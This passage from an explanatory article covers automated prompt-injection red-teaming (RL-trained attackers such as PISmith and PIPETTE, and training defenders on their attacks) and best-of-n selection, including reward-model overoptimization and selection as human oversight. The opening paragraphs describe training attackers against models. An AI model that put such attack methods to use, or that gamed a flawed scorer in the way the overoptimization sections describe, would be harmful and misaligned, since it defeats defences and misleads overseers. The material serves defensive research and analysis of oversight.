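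They also tested whether more successful attacks make better training material for a defender. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the defender failed on 47.5 percent of test tasks under the strongest unseen attack, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of four comparisons, but there were only 40 test tasks, and the other three comparisons differed by one or two tasks each. The study shows that a high success rate doesn't guarantee useful training data, but it doesn't show that a high success rate generally makes the data worse.

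PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds and the current dictionary explains it poorly. Rewording a known strategy earns almost nothing, because the dictionary already explains it. With this reward, the score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60 and 0.77 against the two target models. Defenders trained with the full system failed on at most 10 percent of tasks in one benchmark, even when attackers could adapt over hundreds of attempts. That result reflects both the broader attacks and a new method of training the defender. The reward depends on a language model to recognise strategies, and an attacker might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

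Another approach is to list the kinds of variety in advance. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, arrange attacks in a grid by type of harm and style of attack, and reward attackers for producing the combination assigned to them. They also train several specialised attackers instead of one. This increased coverage of the grid by 27.6 percent over earlier methods. Rewording an attack fills a new cell only if it changes the style or the type of harm. Even full coverage could miss a kind of failure that the researchers didn't list.

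## Best-of-n selection and oversight

Repeated sampling can also improve the answers users receive. In best-of-n selection, a program independently draws n answers to one prompt, a scorer rates each answer, and the program returns the highest-rated one. The scorer can be a reward model, an automatic check or a person. Selection doesn't change the language model's weights, so any improvement has to come from differences among the n answers, which preference training reduces.

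### How far selection moves the output

Suppose that no two answers have the same score. Rank all the answers a model can give on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n samples lands below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from the original model is then the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which works out to

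ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is in natural-log units, or nats. At n = 16 it is 1.84 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, because a real model can give the same answer twice. Many papers have used the formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a good answer and a bad one with equal probability. Selection can at most make the good answer certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

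They also prove that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two samples are identical. This error is negligible for long, varied answers but can be large when the model puts most of its probability on a few answers. If one answer has probability 0.95 and is also the best, the divergence is at most about 0.05 nats, however many samples are drawn. If the remaining 5 percent is a better answer, best-of-16 returns it 56 percent of the time, and the divergence is 1.01 nats.

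The gain in score depends on how widely the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this gain with the most that any method could achieve at the same KL divergence, which is the standard deviation times √(2 KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive this limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

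| n | KL bound (nats) | Average gain of best-of-n (standard deviations) | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

In this idealised case, best-of-n is close to the limit, so a better method could add little. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation halves the gain. A model with half the standard deviation needs almost 3,000 samples to match the gain that the original model gets from 16.

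A model whose answers vary less in quality can still give better final answers if its average is higher. Suppose a base model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while a tuned model's have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers has an average quality of 3.5 for the base model and 4.8 for the tuned one. The base model needs about 450 samples to catch up, and does so only if the scorer always recognises the best answer.

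### Selecting after training on the same scores

Preference training already shifts probability toward high-reward answers, so best-of-n selection with the same reward adds less. For example, two answers, A and B, might be equally likely before training, with A's reward higher by 0.405, the gap that corresponds to a 60–40 preference. Before training, best-of-16 almost always returns A, which raises the average reward by 0.20. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the tuned model already gives A 98.3 percent of the time, so best-of-16 can add only 0.007.

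This assumes there is a best answer to reach. If rewards were exactly normal under the starting model, with standard deviation σ, optimal training would raise their mean by σ²/β and leave their spread unchanged, so selection would gain as much after training as before. But with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the mean would rise by ten standard deviations, to answers so rare that the starting model would practically never write one. Real models probably run out of better answers, or of reliable scores, long before that.

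An independent scorer, such as one that checks facts when training rewarded helpfulness, may add more, but only where the samples still differ. Suppose a fact-checker scores B above A. Sixteen samples from the tuned model include B only 24 percent of the time, so in about three cases out of four the fact-checker has no B to select. Before training, B would almost always have been among the 16.

### Measured gains

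Few studies compare how much best-of-n with a learned reward model helps a base model with how much it helps the tuned version. The closest evidence comes from selecting answers with perfect checkers and majority votes. With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-n is pass@n.

In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, every model solved between 94 and 97 percent of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. A perfect selector would therefore make the base model and the finished Think model about equally accurate, adding about 40 points to the base model's single-attempt accuracy of 56 percent and at most 4 to the Think model's 93 percent. A majority vote among 16 answers, which needs no scorer, raised accuracy by 24 percent for the base model and 0.4 percent for the Think model.

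Much of this difference arises because a model at 93 percent has little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model, whose only fine-tuning was RLVR, and a Think model that had to answer without reasoning, since both were right about 49 percent of the time on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 percent from voting, compared with 7 percent for the Think model. Variety can also reverse the ranking of two tuned models. On HumanEval, the Instruct model solved 81.2 percent of problems with one attempt and 98.2 percent with 16, while the Think model solved 87.7 percent and 95.7 percent. The Instruct and Think models had gone through RLVR as well as DPO, so preference training isn't the only possible cause.

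Another RLVR result shows how alike the candidates can become. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3-4B base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings (the first 300 characters), and its RLVR version produced 3.2. A hybrid that adopted only some of the RLVR model's token choices produced 9.7. The hybrid was almost as accurate as the RLVR model on a single attempt (19.0 against 19.8 percent), and with 256 attempts at competition problems it solved 70.0 percent, compared with the RLVR model's 63.0 percent. So making a model more accurate with RLVR doesn't have to reduce variety this much.

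The effect of temperature is better documented. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) tested models on 100 short programming problems, using unit tests as a perfect scorer. The table shows the temperatures at which accuracy with 128 samples was within 2 points of its best.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.3 |
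| CodeLlama 7B | 0.7–0.9 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 0.7–1.3 | 0.9–1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.7–1.1 | 0.7–1.1 |

The middle of the range is higher for the tuned model in five of the six pairs, by 0.1 to 0.4, as one would expect if tuned models start out more concentrated. But the researchers tested temperatures in steps of about 0.2 and used 100 problems, so a 2-point difference is two problems. On mathematics problems with majority voting, the range was higher for the tuned model in three pairs and lower in one. The comparison also doesn't separate preference training from SFT.

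A low temperature reduces accuracy when a program selects among many samples. Across 13 models, accuracy on the programming problems was on average 22.5 percent lower at T = 0.1 than at the best temperature, but only 0.9 percent lower at T = 0.9. With majority voting on mathematics, the losses were 8.6 percent at T = 0.1 and 3.1 percent at T = 0.9. Best-of-n can succeed with more bad answers than voting can because it needs only one good answer.

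Du and colleagues also found that a model's entropy rises slowly with temperature and then jumps, much as the probability of unsuitable tail tokens suddenly rises in the single-token worked example. They choose a temperature near the start of the jump, which requires no labelled data and came within about 0.5 percent of the best accuracy on average. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that the best possible mixture of temperatures usually improves pass@k only modestly over a single temperature chosen for the number of samples.

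### When the scorer is wrong

A learned scorer makes mistakes, and a larger n gives it more chances to make one. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels to do the selecting. As n grew, the selected answers' scores from a small model kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain followed

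R(d) = d(a − b d),

where a and b depend on the small model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that value, which is four times the divergence. If it peaks at 16 samples, for example, nothing remains of it at about 4,200. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results at up to 60,000.

Random error explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the gain in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers is on average only 1.25 above the mean in quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. If tuning halves the standard deviation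 of quality but not of the errors, the gain falls to 0.39. Concentration can therefore reduce the gain by much more than half when the scorer is noisy. But similar answers probably receive similar errors, and if the standard deviation of the errors also halves, the gain falls only to 0.62.

In this simple model, random error reduces the gain but can't make quality fall as n grows. Quality falls only if the scorer badly overrates some rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but receives the top score. The program returns it 0.1 percent of the time with one sample, 1.6 percent with 16 and 63 percent with 1,000.

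Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a bound. For a better distribution π* that selection tries to match, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

R C L / n + √(n ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward, L is a logarithmic factor and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's own answers. The bound applies once n is somewhat larger than C, the coverage, which is the average of π*(y)/π0(y) over answers drawn from π*. The first term shrinks with n because good answers become more likely to appear, and the second grows because overrated answers do too.

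If only one answer is good and the model gives it 5 percent of the time, C is 20. If tuning cuts that to 0.1 percent, C is 1,000, and the program needs thousands of samples to find the answer reliably. At that point, even a small scoring error can be serious.

Huang and colleagues also define a stricter measure, uniform coverage, which is the largest ratio instead of the average one. Suppose π* gives answer A 99 percent of the time and answer B 1 percent of the time, while the model nearly always gives A and gives B once in 10,000 samples. The average ratio is about 2, but the largest is 100. When uniform coverage is good, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the best possible guarantee. When only average coverage is good, it can fall short of the best possible guarantee for any choice of n. Huang and colleagues propose a method that accepts each answer with a probability that depends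 on how far its score exceeds a threshold, so that the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

They tested best-of-8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small tuned model from Microsoft, with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sample.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
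| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With the weakest scorer, selection made the model 5.6 percent worse on GSM8K. The new method produced a gain of 0.9 percent instead, but many of its other advantages were within the margin of error. The choice of scorer mattered far more than the choice of method. The results also show that selection can still help a tuned model considerably, at least on hard problems with one correct answer.

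Training a scorer on more preference data makes it safer to use for selecting answers, but the improvement is slow. Aouad and colleagues prove that with M comparisons, the gain in true reward from selection can't exceed σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 percent. In their tests on the tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the best true gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well. They report gains in standard deviations, so the results don't show how much tuning had already reduced σ.

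Concentrating a model's output can protect selection from a flawed scorer. If training has made the answers that the scorer overrates rare, selection seldom finds them, and the scorer has to be accurate only on a narrow range of answers. This protection fails if training used the same scorer, because training will then have made those answers more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls with more optimization under DPO and similar methods, as it does under RLHF. A tuned model may therefore be past the peak before anyone selects among its answers.

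Sampling from a better model doesn't necessarily make the reward model's scores more accurate. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gave better answers and gained less from selection, but the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores was almost the same for both. Because they compared models of different sizes, the result may not apply to differences caused by preference training.

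### Adjusting the model and the scorer together

Best-of-n always trusts the scorer's first choice. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead balance the scorer against the language model's own probabilities. Their target distribution is proportional to

π0(y)^k exp(w r(y)),

where k is the inverse of a whole-answer temperature and w is the weight on the reward. With k = 1 and w = 1/β, this is the ordinary optimum of preference training. A larger k favours answers the model finds likely, and k = 0 ignores the model's probabilities. To approximate this distribution, the program draws n answers at the usual settings and picks one at random, with probability proportional to π0(y)^(k − 1) exp(w r(y)). Because it reweights finished answers, it can imitate a whole-answer temperature, which token-level temperature can't do.

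The researchers choose k and w on 200 questions with known answers, so that an unreliable scorer receives little weight. In one test, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answered multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers set how often an artificial scorer was right. The model alone was right 63.4 percent of the time with sampling and 66.1 percent with greedy decoding. Combining the model and the scorer generally worked better than using either alone. When the scorer was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the level of random guessing, the best w was negative, because a scorer that is reliably wrong shows which answers to avoid.

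In a second test, four small models each generated up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem. Each model then scored every answer by the average log-probability per token it assigned to that answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 20 to 200 samples.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Strongest best-of-n method | Highest calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
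| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 points to best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, which also gained least from selection of any kind. Its smaller gains could reflect less variety among its answers, but the judges also differed. Phi-3.5-mini's answers were judged only by weaker models, while the other three models had Phi-3.5-mini as a judge, and calibration gave it by far the largest weight for the two weakest.

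Using a model's own log-probability as a score is also limited because the gain in true reward from favouring likely answers depends on the covariance between true reward and log-probability, as Tomihari and Sato prove. There is little or no gain if likely answers aren't better or if the answers hardly differ.

The calibration also needs questions with known answers, which are scarce for the open-ended requests where people rely most on learned scorers. Whatever the values of k and w, selection cannot return an answer that the model never sampled.

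### Selection as oversight

A reward model or person who picks among candidates acts as an overseer, deciding which answer the user sees. The overseer's influence depends on how much the candidates differ. If one answer has probability 0.95, all 16 samples give the same answer 44 percent of the time, and this rises to 85 percent if the probability is 0.99. In those cases, an overseer who must pick one of the samples has no influence on the answer. An overseer who may reject all of them can still block a bad answer, but can't replace it with a better one.

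If 16 differently worded summaries of a report all leave out the same important risk, the overseer can pick the clearest summary but not one that mentions the risk. Preference fine-tuning can make wording more varied while making meaning less varied, so the number of different texts can greatly overstate how much choice the overseer has.

A narrower choice can be better if the candidates are good. In the earlier example with averages of 0 and 3, suppose the scorer's errors are as large as the spread of the base model's answers. The answer it picks from 16 base answers then has an average quality of 2.5, which is below the tuned model's average of 3 without any selection. An overseer with limited time or expertise may do better with uniformly good candidates than with a wide choice that they can't judge reliably.

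Agreement among a tuned model's answers can also mislead an overseer who treats it as evidence that they are correct. Suppose a set of two-option questions is half easy and half hard. A calibrated model gives its preferred answer 95 percent of the time on easy questions and 60 percent on hard ones, and that answer is right at the same rates. If the model is sampled 16 times per question, all the samples agree on 44 percent of the easy questions but only 0.03 percent of the hard ones. Full agreement therefore suggests that the question is easy, and the answer is right about 95 percent of the time.

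Now suppose tuning raises the probability of the model's most likely answer to 99 percent on every question, without changing which answer that is. All 16 samples agree on 85 percent of both the easy and the hard questions. When they agree, the answer is right 77.5 percent of the time, the same as the average for all questions, so agreement doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct.

Real models fall between these extremes, but voting can fail when a model's answers share a misconception. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common false beliefs, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote among 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model they tested. The base model showed the same pattern, so tuning isn't the only cause.

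The analysis of combined scorers by Wang and colleagues shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If m equally reliable judges have normally distributed scores with a correlation of η between each pair, they provide as much evidence as

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent judges. Sixteen judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1. An overseer therefore learns more from a second source with different weaknesses, such as another developer's model or a check against documents, than from drawing more samples. Asking one model for several different answers in a single message can restore some choice, but if the model has to make the answers differ, neither agreement nor disagreement among them is good evidence of which is right.
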